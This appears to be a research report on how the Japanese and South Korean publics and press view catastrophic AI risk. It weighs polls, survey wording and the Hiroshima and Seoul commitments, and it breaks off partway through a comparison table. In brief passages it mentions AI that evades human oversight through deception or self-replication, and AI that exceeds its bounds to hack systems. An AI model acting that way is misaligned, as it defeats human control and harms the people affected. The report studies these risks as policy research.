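# Public Opinion and Media Attention to Catastrophic AI Risk in Japan and South Korea

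## What Japan and South Korea promised on frontier AI, and the question of public demand

Japan and South Korea hosted two of the earliest rounds of international talks on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, while it chaired the G7. South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit with the United Kingdom in May 2024, six months after the first summit at Bletchley Park in England. The talks produced a code of conduct for AI developers and promises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Both countries later passed national AI laws. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on voluntary cooperation, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. But the promises about the gravest dangers found little political support in either country, possibly because the public never asked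 for more.

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. AI could also contribute to mass death without any loss of control, for example if a terrorist built a biological weapon with the help of a chatbot that did exactly as its user asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), part of a series of scientific assessments that the governments at Seoul agreed to support, defines loss of control similarly. It excludes "passive" loss of control, where people lose control because they rely too heavily on AI to make decisions. A survey respondent who says "we will depend on AI too much" may mean only this passive kind. Experts disagree widely about the more serious kind. Some consider human extinction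 plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### The two sets of promises

The main text from the Japanese side is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The group's leaders welcomed it on 30 October 2023 in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on developers to apply it. The code consists of eleven actions, from testing models before release to sharing information about incidents. Under the first action, developers undertake to pay attention to a list of risks, several of them severe: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and an event whose chain reaction could affect an entire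 city. The list also includes bias, disinformation and privacy. The word "extinction" does not appear. The G7 offered the code as "voluntary guidance", with no penalty for ignoring it. Seven Japanese firms, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, were among the companies that pledged to report on their practices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, runs the reporting scheme and received 25 reports in the first round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

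At Seoul, companies and governments made separate promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, China's Zhipu.ai and the South Korean firms Naver and Samsung Electronics, agreed to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set their own thresholds. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the governments' texts. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement; Japan and South Korea signed both. The ministers said a frontier model could pose a severe risk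 by helping non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight through deception or unauthorised self-replication. Evading oversight is the closest either process came to naming loss of control.

Neither South Korean signatory, Naver or Samsung, has clearly kept or broken its promise. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists companies' frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. As of December 2025, the list included one from Naver, while Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit, and none of the twenty signatories is Japanese.

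### Political support that can be checked

Follow-through on a voluntary promise depends on national politics. In the Hiroshima code, the G7 asked developers to act while governments worked on more lasting and detailed rules. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report for the summits, said more bluntly in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that the company pledges "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

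Domestic political support for the promises in Japan and South Korea can be judged from five kinds of public record: bills, party platforms, budgets, parliamentary questions and leaders' speeches. Each counts only where it deals with catastrophic AI risk. For example, a bill requiring developers to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon counts, but a bill against deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voice recordings made with AI) does not.

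The restriction matters because support for AI in general can be very large. Chang's *The Lee Jae-myung Administration's Artificial Intelligence Promotion Policy* reports that South Korean President Lee Jae-myung campaigned on a pledge to invest 100 trillion won in AI, and that his first budget proposal gave AI projects 10.1 trillion won for 2026. "Securing AI safety and trust" is one of four parts of the administration's programme. Within that part, only spending on severe risks, such as testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, would show support for what the government promised at Seoul.

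Speeches need the same scrutiny. In March 2026 Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, called for a "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI ecosystem" in a message to a Tokyo meeting of the Hiroshima process's supporting countries, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That phrase could refer to privacy as easily as to self-replicating models, and the audience was officials, companies and experts from 35 countries and regions. A speech to the Diet, Japan's parliament, about losing control of AI would be far better evidence of public demand, though it should still count for less than a budget line or a binding clause in a bill.

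### Worry, priority and pressure

Polls on AI often measure only stated concern, the share of people who say they are worried when asked about a named risk. Salience is how prominent an issue is, measured by whether people name it unprompted or rank it high, and by its share of press coverage. Domestic demand is pressure on a government to act from its own voters, parties, unions, companies and campaign groups.

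Earthquakes show how much stated concern, salience and domestic demand can differ. In autumn 2023 the Mainichi newspaper and Saitama University polled 1,265 people across Japan, mostly by post. Stated concern was high, with 78% anxious about a disaster such as a big earthquake or torrential rain (Matsumoto (松本), 2024, *毎日新聞社・埼玉大学社会調査研究センター 共同時事世論調査「日本の世論 2023」*). Salience was much lower. When the same people had to choose their single greatest worry, 9% chose earthquakes and other disasters, against 38% for life in old age. One part of domestic demand is what voters consider at an election. After the lower house election of October 2024, 14.6% of 1,681 respondents ticked disaster prevention among the policy issues they had considered, and 61.7% ticked the economy (Association for Promoting Fair Elections (明るい選挙推進協会), 2025, *「第50回衆議院議員総選挙に関する意識調査」調査票*).

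The election poll had different respondents and a different question, so the drop from 78% to 14.6% is only a rough guide. The Mainichi poll allows a cleaner comparison on global warming because the same people answered both questions. In that poll, 76% called its effect on their own lives serious, and 32% said they gave weight to what parties and candidates said about it when they voted.

*Japanese Oriented Toward Personal Safety and Security* (Ishii, 2026) reports a survey of more than 2,000 people in which large-scale disasters still ranked near the top of the public's anxieties in early 2026. Japan has enforced strict earthquake building codes for decades, although few people base their vote on them. When every party agrees on an issue, voters can't use it to choose between parties. So the fact that few people vote on a danger is, on its own, weak evidence that a government will neglect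 it.

Neither the Mainichi list of greatest worries nor the election list of policy issues included AI, so respondents worried about it could only choose "other". Elsewhere, the Mainichi questionnaire offered labour-saving technology such as AI as an answer to worker shortages, and 58% chose it. A low rank for catastrophic AI risk is informative only where pollsters gave people a way to name it.

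### From warnings to policy

According to the demand explanation, warnings and incidents lead to press coverage, coverage makes the issue a higher priority for the public, the public then puts pressure on politicians, and that pressure produces policy. Weak political support would then result from a break early in this chain, such as a press that hardly covered the subject or a public that read the stories but ranked other issues higher.

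Even if public demand is weak, that explains nothing unless politicians would have responded to a worried and vocal public. A poll in which almost nobody ranks AI extinction as a priority is evidence of weak demand, but it doesn't show how politicians would have responded to stronger demand.

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk from AI. Researchers can test whether such warnings increase press coverage by counting the articles on extinction or loss of control in Japanese and Korean newspapers before and after them. Because AI coverage of every kind has grown, an increase would support the link only if these articles also became a larger share of all AI coverage. No increase after a major warning would count against the link, as would an increase that came only with the Hiroshima and Seoul meetings, since the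 press would then be following governments.

Communication scholars call the effect of media coverage on public priorities agenda-setting. The right evidence for it is repeated polling on those priorities, as in Ipsos' *世界が懸念していること* (2026), the Japanese edition of its What Worries the World survey, in which people in 30 countries pick the most important issues facing their own country. The link would look sound if catastrophic AI risk rose in a poll like that after a burst of coverage, and rose most among people who follow the news closely. Heavy coverage with no change in priorities would count against it, as would a rise in priority that came before the coverage.

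Counting articles is not enough to show what the public wants, because the effect of coverage also depends on framing, the aspect of an issue that a story puts first, such as danger, economic opportunity or foreign rivalry. A hundred stories about falling behind China could lead readers to see AI as a high priority and want faster development. If no poll in one of the two countries has asked a comparable question, the link between coverage and public opinion is untested there, and the lack of a poll doesn't show that the public is unconcerned.

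Evidence that public priority leads to political pressure would be voters, unions or campaign groups raising the risk with politicians through petitions, union demands or meetings with legislators, or people saying the issue affected their vote. It would count against this link if many people ranked the risk high but nobody organised around it, or if the pressure came from companies or a few experts while the wider public paid no attention.

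Some records can be evidence of both pressure and political support. An opposition member's question in parliament, for example, puts pressure on the government and is also one of the five signs of support. Counting the same question as both cause and effect would make pressure appear to produce support every time. Evidence of pressure should therefore come mainly from outside parliament.

If public pressure led to a policy, groups should have made their demands before the bill or budget line appeared, and the text should contain something they asked for. Comparing issues gives stronger evidence. If the same government, in the same years, acted faster on the AI harms that drew more pressure, that would suggest politicians respond to demand, though some harms may be easier to legislate against for reasons unrelated to voters. Pressure that got no response would count against the link.

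Japan and South Korea may have made their promises on frontier AI without pressure from their own voters. If so, public demand was not necessary for making the promises, though it might still be necessary for keeping them. Other motives, such as industrial strategy or relations with Washington, could also have kept government support weak whatever the public thought.

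## How each public feels about AI in general, and what the survey questions measure

Most surveys of Japanese and South Korean opinion on AI cover the technology in general. Someone can be excited about chatbots and still fear that people will lose control of a future system, so these surveys can't replace questions about catastrophic AI risk. They do show the general attitudes toward AI that people have when they hear warnings about it. They also show how much reported worry depends on the question asked, which matters when someone cites a poll as proof that voters do or don't want action.

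### Mixed feelings in both countries

The best comparison comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on a 25-country survey. Interviewers telephoned nationally representative samples of adults in Japan and South Korea between January and April 2025. They asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

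| Pew survey, spring 2025 | Japan | South Korea | Median of 25 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 28% | 16% | 34% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 55% | 61% | 42% |
| More excited than concerned | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 53% | 21% | 34% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI effectively | 41% | 55% | 55% |

In South Korea, 16% of people were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share in any of the 25 countries, but another 61% were equally concerned and excited, so 77% had at least some concern. South Korea and Japan had the two largest shares of people who felt both ways equally.

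The same sum gives 83% for Japan and 88% for the United States, where 50% were mainly concerned. South Korea's gap with the United States shrinks from 34 points to 11, and seven countries have a lower figure than South Korea. Adding the middle group to the excited side is just as legitimate, and gives 83% of South Koreans, 71% of Japanese and 48% of Americans with at least some excitement.

A minister promoting AI could cite the 16% and a campaigner for regulation the 77%, and both would be quoting Pew correctly. The 16% counts people whose concern outweighs their excitement, who are probably the most likely to support limits on AI. The 77% is an upper limit on concern, since it includes people with mild doubts about a technology they mostly like.

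Concern about AI rose with age in Japan but did not differ significantly by age in South Korea. In Japan, 38% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, against 16% of those aged 35 to 49 and 14% of those under 35. Japanese adults under 50 were about as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned, so most of the 12-point gap between the two countries came from older Japanese. Awareness fell with age in both countries. In Japan, 77% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 39% of those 50 and over. The South Korean figures were 52% and 6%.

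In its yearly AI Monitor, the polling company Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited, and separately whether they make them nervous. In the 2026 edition, 74% of South Koreans were excited, and Ipsos (2026) grouped them with the Chinese (83%) and Indonesians (76%) as highly enthusiastic. Indians and Thais were as excited but much more nervous. Ipsos treated Japan as a case of its own, separate from these countries and from Australia and New Zealand, where about two thirds of people were nervous.

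A year earlier, 69% of South Koreans and 46% of Japanese were excited about AI, according to The Nation Thailand's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind*. Japan's figure was low for Asia but higher than those of Canada (36%), Belgium (37%) and France (38%). In Pew's survey, the share of Japanese who were mainly excited matched the 25-country median.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, takes its general attitude figures from the 2025 surveys by Ipsos and Pew, so it does not independently confirm those surveys' findings. It reports that the share of people worldwide who agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while 52% said the products made them nervous.

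The polling firm Gallup, with funding or other support from Microsoft, added questions on AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries.

The first results cover 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern overall, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 countries. These headline results don't show where Japan or South Korea stands.

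Five days before Gallup's release, Pew published a newer survey, also of 37 countries, with a gloomier headline. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries and had grown in some places. Japan and South Korea are both high-income countries, so the figures from spring 2025 may understate how concerned their publics are now.

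### How wording and samples move the figures

In surveys that were both under way in late March 2025, Pew found that 22% of South Koreans were mainly excited about AI, while Ipsos found that 69% were excited. The gap is far larger than the sampling error for samples of about 1,000 people, which is roughly three points either way. Most of it probably comes from how the pollsters asked about AI.

Answers to survey questions about AI depend partly on what respondents think "AI" means. Pew's interviewers described it as technology "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. Gallup tried a similarly abstract definition in interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that it confused them. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that most participants took AI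 to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". Gallup therefore chose a definition that lists common uses and names particular products. It held no test interviews in Japan or South Korea. If people there also take AI to mean chatbots, their answers about AI in daily life mostly reflect their opinion of chatbots, and a favourable answer does not necessarily mean they have thought about losing control of AI.

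Prompting people by naming the topic also raises the figures. Someone who has never thought about a danger can still agree that it is worrying once an interviewer mentions it. The effect can be large, as the Mainichi poll on disasters showed.

The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people worry a little about loss of control, but only 5 worry about it more than any other AI risk. A yes-or-no question would give 60%, while a list from which the same people choose one risk would give 5%. A list from which they may choose three would give something in between, and a list that left out loss of control would give zero.

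When a survey asks people whether they agree with separate statements, as Ipsos does, the same person can be counted as both excited and nervous about AI. In India, 79% agreed that AI made them excited and 63% that it made them nervous, so at least 42% must have agreed with both. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which would raise both shares.

Pew's single question makes people weigh excitement against concern, so it depends mostly on the middle option to capture mixed feelings. Gallup at first planned to ask whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, with no middle option, but participants resisted. One Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and the question would have recorded her simply as hopeful. Gallup replaced it with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry.

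If Pew had offered no middle option and its undecided respondents had split in the same proportions as those who took a side, about 42% of South Koreans and 63% of Japanese would have been mainly concerned. Most South Koreans would then have been mainly excited and most Japanese mainly concerned, but nobody knows whether the undecided would have split that way. In a separate survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each country in autumn 2025. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% in both countries expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, on a two-way question from that research, and places Japan among the most optimistic countries. The chart beside that passage shows a different question, about innovation and regulation, so the 60% figure needs some caution.

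Cross-cultural psychologists have often reported that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a rating scale more readily than Americans do. If so, some of Japan's 55% may reflect this habit rather than a feeling about AI. Japanese answers to two other Pew questions hint at this. Asked whether they trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37% chose "not sure", and 27% did so when asked about the United States, the highest share in the survey for each question. Still, "equally concerned and excited" describes two feelings, not a neutral midpoint, and 53% of Germans chose it too. South Koreans chose it more often than the Japanese, although fewer of them were "not sure" about regulators. The habit may enlarge the middle group in Japan but is unlikely to account for all of it.

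People who hear the options over the telephone tend to favour the last ones, and they may give a milder answer to a live interviewer than to a screen. Pew's results list "equally concerned and excited" last. If interviewers read the options in that order, telephone polling would have raised the share choosing this middle answer in both countries.

Online polls miss people who rarely use the internet. Across the countries in Pew's survey, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. A sample with too few older people would also change the result in Japan. If adults under 35, those aged 35 to 49 and those 50 and over each made up a third of the sample, Pew's age figures would give about 23% mainly concerned instead of 28%. Pollsters can correct the age mix by giving older respondents more weight, but this doesn't account for older people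 who never go online, whose views may differ from those of older people who do.

### Why Japan is less enthusiastic than its neighbours

In March 2026 the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* proposed three causes of Japanese pessimism about AI: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in authorities, and little use of AI combined with worries about its risks. It started from the 2024 Ipsos survey, in which Japanese respondents were pessimistic on several measures, though slightly less so than in 2022.

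There is plenty of evidence that AI use is low in Japan, but it is getting old. In a 2023 survey cited by the foundation, only 36% of Japanese 18-year-olds had used generative AI. An OECD comparison found that around 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30% to 55% in other countries. When giving reasons for not using AI, about 40% of people said it was unnecessary in their lives, and slightly more said they didn't know how to use it. The foundation acknowledges that low expectations of AI could also cause low use by giving people less reason to try it.

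AI use has since grown quickly, which allows a rough test of whether familiarity increases confidence in AI. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that Japan, South Korea and Thailand saw the greatest movement in AI adoption in early 2026, and attributes part of Asia's growth to better performance in Asian languages. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each gained 15.5 points in their share of Japanese users within a year, and that trust in them rose along with use. This fits the idea, but trust in a brand is narrower than enthusiasm for AI, and better products could have raised both use and trust.

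South Korea also fits the pattern. Digital Today reports that 37.1% of its working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up 6.4 points in three months, the steepest growth in the world. Yet *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful for the future in Gallup's survey, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". More use may make the Japanese public like AI products better without making it less worried about where AI is heading.

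Lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation, at least if knowledge means having heard about AI. In Pew's 25-country survey, 53% of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in any country and more than twice South Korea's. Many Japanese seem to have heard a lot about AI before learning to use it. Weak support at work may be part of the reason. In a 47-country survey that Stanford HAI reproduces, employees in Japan, South Korea and Portugal reported the least support for AI literacy. But South Korea's public is enthusiastic about AI despite this low support, which weakens the explanation.

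The awareness figures don't support the idea that hearing more about AI, through the news or otherwise, is enough to alarm people. Japan had the most informed public by this measure but the sixth-lowest level of concern among the 25 countries. South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were about twice as likely to be mainly excited as those who had heard a little (39% against 19%), though people who like a technology may simply read more about it.

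Distrust is a better-supported explanation. Poushter and colleagues found that 52% of Japanese who were mainly excited about AI trusted their own country to regulate it effectively, against 32% of those who were mainly concerned. In South Korea the shares were 66% and 40%, so the Japanese were less trusting in both groups. Low trust could make people wary of a technology that officials and large companies promote, as the foundation argues. But disliking AI could equally lead people to doubt that anyone can regulate it, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

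The economic explanation rests on similar correlations. The foundation cites research finding that people who feared losing their jobs to AI viewed it more negatively, and surveys showing that the Japanese are gloomier about the economy than other Asian publics. Japan's age structure belongs with these causes. Japan had the highest median age of the countries in the 2025 comparison of excitement about AI, and Pew found that people mainly concerned about AI were concentrated among those aged 50 and over.

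### Shinto, robot fiction and the idea of a welcoming Japan

A popular account of Japanese culture says that Japanese people welcome robots and AI because Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, holds that spirits can dwell in objects, or because they grew up with friendly fictional robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon while Western audiences watched *The Terminator*. If either were the main influence on opinion, few Japanese people would take warnings about dangerous AI seriously, regardless of what newspapers printed.

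The surveys do not support the prediction that the Japanese public would be unusually enthusiastic about AI. In 2025, excitement was 23 points lower in Japan than in South Korea, where Shinto has hardly any following. Indonesia's mostly Muslim public was even more excited in 2026.

A more modest claim would be that the culture makes people less afraid of AI without making them keen on it. This is consistent with Japan's 28% mainly concerned, below the 25-country median of 34%. But the share was even lower in India, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey, which have neither Shinto nor Japan's tradition of robot comics. The age gap is also hard to explain this way. Japanese people over 50 are more than twice as likely as younger people to be mainly concerned about AI, though they too grew up with friendly robots. *Astro Boy* began as a comic in the 1950s and reached television in 1963.

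Culture could still matter in ways that national averages don't show. Affection for a fictional robot may shape how people feel about a robot in a care home but not about a chatbot. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to ask the same people about their beliefs, childhood reading and views on AI. "We Mostly Think Alike", a study cited by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, compared individuals' attitudes to AI in Sweden and Japan and linked negative views to the fear of being replaced at work.

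## How many people in Japan and South Korea fear extinction or loss of control

The best-known surveys of Japanese and South Korean opinion don't show what share of either public fears extinction or loss of control. A few cover related fears. In December 2020 a Japanese research firm asked people whether they felt uneasy about being ruled by AI. In June 2026 a 15-country poll that included Japan found loss of human control among the most common fears about AI. There is less evidence on South Korea, mainly a government survey on the benefits and risks of AI and a newspaper's survey of managers who work with AI.

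Newspapers, broadcasters and polling firms in both countries publish many results only in Japanese or Korean, so people abroad may have missed a poll that asked a more direct question. American pollsters asked about the end of humanity several times in 2026, but their results can be compared with Japanese and South Korean ones only where the questions are similar.

### Japan: unease about being ruled by AI

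MS&AD InterRisk Research & Consulting, part of a large Japanese insurance group, ran the 2020 survey. It asked people whether anything about the use of AI made them uneasy and listed several possible concerns, including being ruled by AI. According to Statista's *Share of people who worry about being ruled by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2021), 47% of respondents aged 70 and over felt uneasy about this. Statista's summary doesn't include the sample size.

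People in their sixties were the least worried of any age group, so worry did not rise steadily with age. In Pew's 2025 survey, Japanese people aged 50 and over were far more likely than younger people to be mainly concerned about AI. The jump in worry between people in their sixties and those over 70 could be an effect of small samples.

The phrase "ruled by AI" is also vague. Some respondents may have pictured machines seizing power, and others an algorithm that decides who gets a loan, or a society too dependent on computers to overrule them. That last fear is closer to the "passive" loss of control that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* excludes from its definition.

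The survey took place almost two years before the release of ChatGPT and more than two years before AI scientists signed the extinction statement of May 2023, so neither can explain the answers. Many older Japanese people were already willing to call rule by AI a worry when someone suggested it to them, but the figure is weak evidence of opinion in 2026.

A more recent academic survey asked about six AI risks, but loss of control was not among them. Tanibe Tetsushi, then at Waseda University, surveyed 1,000 people aged 20 to 69 online in December 2024. Tanibe's (谷辺) *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (2026) lists the risks as excessive trust in AI, unemployment, declining mental abilities, weaker human relationships, damage to human dignity, and risks that nobody had anticipated. The last drew the most agreement, at 65.8%.

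This answer could include extinction, but it could equally include a new kind of fraud. Tanibe drew on a long-standing distinction in risk research between dread, the fear of terrible consequences, and unease about anything unfamiliar. In Tanibe's reading, the respondents mostly felt unease, and worried more about not knowing what would happen than about any particular outcome.

In the survey, people who knew more about science or were more interested in it were more likely to expect unforeseen risks, but they were no more worried than others about the five specific risks. People who felt that AI was a familiar part of their lives were less likely to expect unforeseen risks. Tanibe suggests that worry about unforeseen risks could fade as AI products spread, but that people who follow science news may become more worried because they see how quickly the technology is changing.

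The respondents mostly thought of AI as a machine that follows rules and rarely makes mistakes. Few thought it could adapt to the unexpected. People with this view may find it hard to imagine a system that deceives its operators or copies itself to another computer. Yet those who held it most strongly were more likely to expect unforeseen risks. Tanibe's explanation is that a machine that follows its rules exactly may do the wrong thing in a situation they don't cover.

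Tanibe also asked whether developers should press ahead with a single system that can do many kinds of intellectual work, a description of artificial general intelligence. The average answer was 3.58 on a scale from 1 (they should not) to 5 (they should). This suggests no broad resistance to building very capable AI, but the question did not mention any danger. An American poll that had first asked about human survival would probably have found less support.

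Tanibe warns against using the percentages to estimate national opinion, because the respondents came from a commercial web panel. About 35% of them had used generative AI, compared with 26.7% in a government survey for 2024. The survey also excluded people over 69, including the group with the 47% figure in 2020.

*AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (Ogawa [小川], 2024) used group interviews and a survey to study Japanese citizens' views on AI regulation. Citizens and the businesses Ogawa interviewed broadly accepted that rules should become stricter as the risk increases. Applied consistently, that principle would put the strictest rules on AI that could cause mass death, but people can accept it without believing that any AI system is that dangerous.

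In the June 2026 poll, the British research firm Public First interviewed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan but not South Korea. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the most common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced AI systems, and that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security.

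These pooled figures give almost no information about Japan alone. Suppose that each country supplied an equal number of respondents and that 34% of the whole sample ranked AI among their top concerns. That could happen if nobody in Japan did so and the other 14 countries averaged about 36%, or if 60% of Japanese respondents did so and the others averaged about 32%.

GZERO Media reported that people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better. The five most negative countries were the United States, Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Japan's absence from that list fits its middling position in the Pew survey, although the finding concerns AI's overall effect on society, not the fear of losing control.

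### South Korea: a ministry's survey and 143 managers

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT surveyed 765 people online about the safety, reliability and ethics of AI between 12 June and 12 July 2024, starting about three weeks after the Seoul summit. According to Maeil Business Newspaper's (매일경제) *Six out of 10 Koreans believe AI brings more benefits than risks*, 57.3% of respondents said the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, 19.1% said the reverse, and 23.7% thought the two were equal.

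The newspaper gives figures for two of the risks that people named, harm from malfunctions and other technical errors (18.5%) and harm from malicious use (18.3%). Both can include catastrophic risks. A malfunction might mean a faulty self-driving car or a system that no longer obeys its operators, and malicious use might mean a voice scam or a biological weapon. If each person could name only one risk and these were the two most common answers, no more than 18.3% named any other single risk, including loss of control.

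Even so, a low share on a list of that kind would not mean that few South Koreans worried about loss of control. The survey is better evidence of how they weigh innovation against regulation. When asked to choose, 55% put innovation first, though 34% thought the most important government policy was to write specific laws and ethical standards for AI. Men made up 55.7% of the sample.

Australia provides a rough comparison. In Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 45% of Australians said in 2024 that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, and 52% said the opposite. The Australian question had no middle answer. Among those who took a side, 75% of South Koreans chose benefits, compared with 46% of Australians. South Koreans were therefore much more positive that year, even allowing for the different question formats and the ministry's online sample.

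By 2026, the share of Australians who saw more benefits than risks had fallen to 34%, and the share who saw more risks than benefits had risen to 64%. South Korean opinion may have moved less, since most South Koreans still told Ipsos in 2026 that AI products excited them. Even so, a two-year-old survey on AI may no longer reflect public opinion.

Of the two South Korean surveys, only one asked directly about human control, and it surveyed managers rather than the public. The *Electronic Times* (전자신문), a technology newspaper, surveyed 143 managers responsible for AI at companies and institutions for its anniversary issue in September 2026. *“아직은…AI가 인간 못따라온다”* (Kwon (권), 2026) reports that 101 of them (70.6%) thought humans could control AI and 42 (29.4%) did not. In the same survey, 109 managers trusted an expert's opinion more than an AI's.

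Kwon notes that the survey took place while concern about AI behaving badly was growing, and acknowledges that the answers may express a hope. Some managers qualified their confidence. One warned that people who trust AI blindly could be misled by errors that many others had made.

Three in ten of the managers, whose job is to manage AI, doubted that humans could control it. They probably know more about AI than the average South Korean, but it is unclear whether they worry more or less than the public. Their work gives them experience of what AI can't do and a reason to defend it, which might make them less worried. But in Tanibe's Japanese sample, people who knew more about science expected more unforeseen risks, so expertise doesn't necessarily reassure people.

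*AI 전문가들이 꼽은 위협 '개인정보·기술 유출'* (Jeong (정), 2026) reports that 102 of the 143 respondents chose leaks as the most imminent threat from AI, with 54 choosing leaks of personal information and digital assets and 48 choosing leaks of core technology and other intellectual property. Asking about the most imminent threat steers people away from dangers they expect later. A manager who thought AI might escape human control in ten years could sensibly have chosen data leaks. One respondent did connect loss of control with leaks, and complained of AI going beyond its bounds to hack systems and leak information.

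### What Americans and Britons told pollsters

Several American polls in September 2026 followed a burst of warnings from people in the AI industry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

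Quinnipiac then asked Americans which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater worry for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%. Most respondents who took a side were therefore more worried about misuse than about loss of control, although either could lead to mass death.

Public First asked 2,064 adults a similar question for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Of these, 17% thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate risk. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause development, while 31% wanted it to continue.

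Earlier in the year, the magazine *The Argument* asked a stricter question in its own survey. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of 3,008 registered voters said in late May and early June that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The share of Americans who "fear extinction" could therefore be 27%, 63% or 73%, depending on the poll. The warnings that came between June and September may explain part of the difference, but the wording must explain much of it, because a person can be somewhat concerned about an event they think is unlikely. If a Japanese newspaper asked whether extinction was likely and got 25%, it would be wrong to report that the Japanese were only a third as worried as Americans.

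Other polls measured related attitudes. CNN and the research firm SSRS asked 1,206 American adults how they felt about AI one day surpassing human intelligence. 88% were concerned and 12% were excited. Kim (김), 2026, reported the poll to South Korean readers in *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*. Those who were concerned might have feared losing control of AI, or only losing their jobs to it.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that an October AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and eight in ten wanted it kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it, and was optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

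According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Because concern did not rise among American conservatives during three years of warnings and rapid progress in AI, it would be unsafe to assume that it rose in Japan or South Korea merely because the same news reached those countries.

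YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of warnings. Its headline is about the impact of AI in general, which can include jobs and schools as well as survival. Britain is a closer parallel to South Korea in one respect, because their governments co-hosted the Seoul summit.

The nearest results from Japan and South Korea rarely match the American questions.

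| Subject | American result | Nearest result from Japan or South Korea | How well they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival | 73% concerned about a threat from future AI (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 47% of Japanese aged 70 and over uneasy about being ruled by AI, 2020 (Statista) | Badly: different dangers, one age group, six years apart |
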